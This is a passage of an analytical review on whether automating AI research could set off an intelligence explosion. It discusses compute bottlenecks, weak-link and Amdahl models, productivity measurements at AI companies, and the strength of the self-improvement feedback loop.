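Davidson's best argument is that researchers need computing power only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic could reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are informative. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, leading companies may now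 have a larger share of the world's chips, in which case they could be running as many large experiments as before.

Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If an improvement works only at large scale, researchers can't find it with a small experiment. But the difference may also have arisen because researchers expected more computing power and looked for methods that would use it well.

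Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power would have little effect until late in the acceleration. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that within a year, better software alone will have the same effect as at least 100,000 times more computing power for training.

The ceiling depends heavily on both α and ρ, though he assumes throughout that α is 0.5 and treats its value as less important than ρ's. With ρ at −0.4, progress could become 316 times as fast if α were 0.1, but only 1.3 times as fast if α were 0.9.

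In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor can replace computing power in AI research. Labor replaced it easily in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. The answer therefore depends on whether progress requires those experiments, and they had too little data to settle this.

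### Weak links

Computing power is only one of the things that research needs. In weak-link models, output depends on many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. In the extreme case, the slowest task sets the pace for everything. Amdahl's formula extends easily from two parts to many. If each task i takes a share sᵢ of the time and becomes xᵢ times as fast, then

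speedup = 1/(s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …).

Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI does each task it automates 1,000 times as fast as people. Automating five tasks doubles the overall pace, automating nine makes it 9.9 times as fast, and automating all ten makes it 1,000 times as fast. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects faster economic growth only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

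Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) applies a model of this kind to American economic history. It finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

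Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are much more cautious than those of many AI researchers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their results that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they assume.

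These forecasts cover the whole economy, including farming, construction and nursing. AI research is mostly done on computers and probably has fewer weak links, so it could speed up long before economic growth does. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, especially on tasks where software can check the results.

### Measurements at AI companies

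Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither figure measures the pace of research. If Claude wrote four-fifths of the code instantly and engineers wrote the rest at their old speed, the code would take a fifth as long to write, but choosing experiments, running them and reviewing the code would take as long as before.

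Surveys give more direct estimates of productivity. Anthropic's employees reported getting about four times as much done with Claude, while technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

METR also tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement, and spent much of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimized and budgets of up to $10,000, but the article describes AI agents' contributions so far as small.

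Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low ones. A new agent may make rapid progress at first and then stop, leaving the harder improvements to people. Its early pace would then be a poor guide to how much research it could do alone.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They found that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results from many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

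To see why, suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. They estimate that this adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, researchers get almost twice as much done. Assuming that r is 1, this eventually makes the algorithms about twice as efficient again. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

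They estimate that each point has actually added about 9 percent to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Each point added about 9 percent if research became four times as productive over those 16 points, and about 4 percent if it became only twice as productive. Research would have had to become about nine times as productive for each point to have added 15 percent.

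The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it assumes that r is 1. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the threshold is between 13 and 8 percent, and the estimate of 9 percent is slightly above the low end of that range. There is also reason to think r is below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in far more effort without a matching increase in progress, r is lower than it seems and the threshold is above 15 percent.

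Two of the paper's authors wrote in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. They can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also puts productivity gains below the threshold but says newer systems are probably approaching it.

Even an accurate measurement of how fast AI is improving would not show whether the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-sustaining feedback, for example because companies are buying more chips.

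### When bottlenecks move

All of these limits apply only if the slow step stays the same. When experiments take up a fifth of the research cycle, the maximum speedup is 5 times, but if researchers redesign the experiments to take a tenth of their original time, the limit rises to 50 times. AI could also raise the limit by taking over a step that people used to do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that all research tasks are necessary to some degree, but that the share only people can do shrinks by μ percent each time technology improves by 1 percent. For example, if μ is 0.5 and people must do 20 percent of the work, a hundredfold improvement in technology reduces their share to 2 percent. By Amdahl's formula, the maximum speedup then rises from 5 times to 50 times. The model deliberately leaves out the possibility that computing power for training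 or experiments becomes the bottleneck.

Removing one bottleneck may also expose another. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only one of the two algorithms a system needs. If both use the same amount of computing power, even reducing one algorithm's use to zero only doubles the system's overall efficiency. They expect progress to come in spurts, each ending unless AI learns to improve the new bottleneck.

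AI may take longest to remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data center projects were canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Faster research would not remove that opposition, though more efficient algorithms could reduce the need for new data centers.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.
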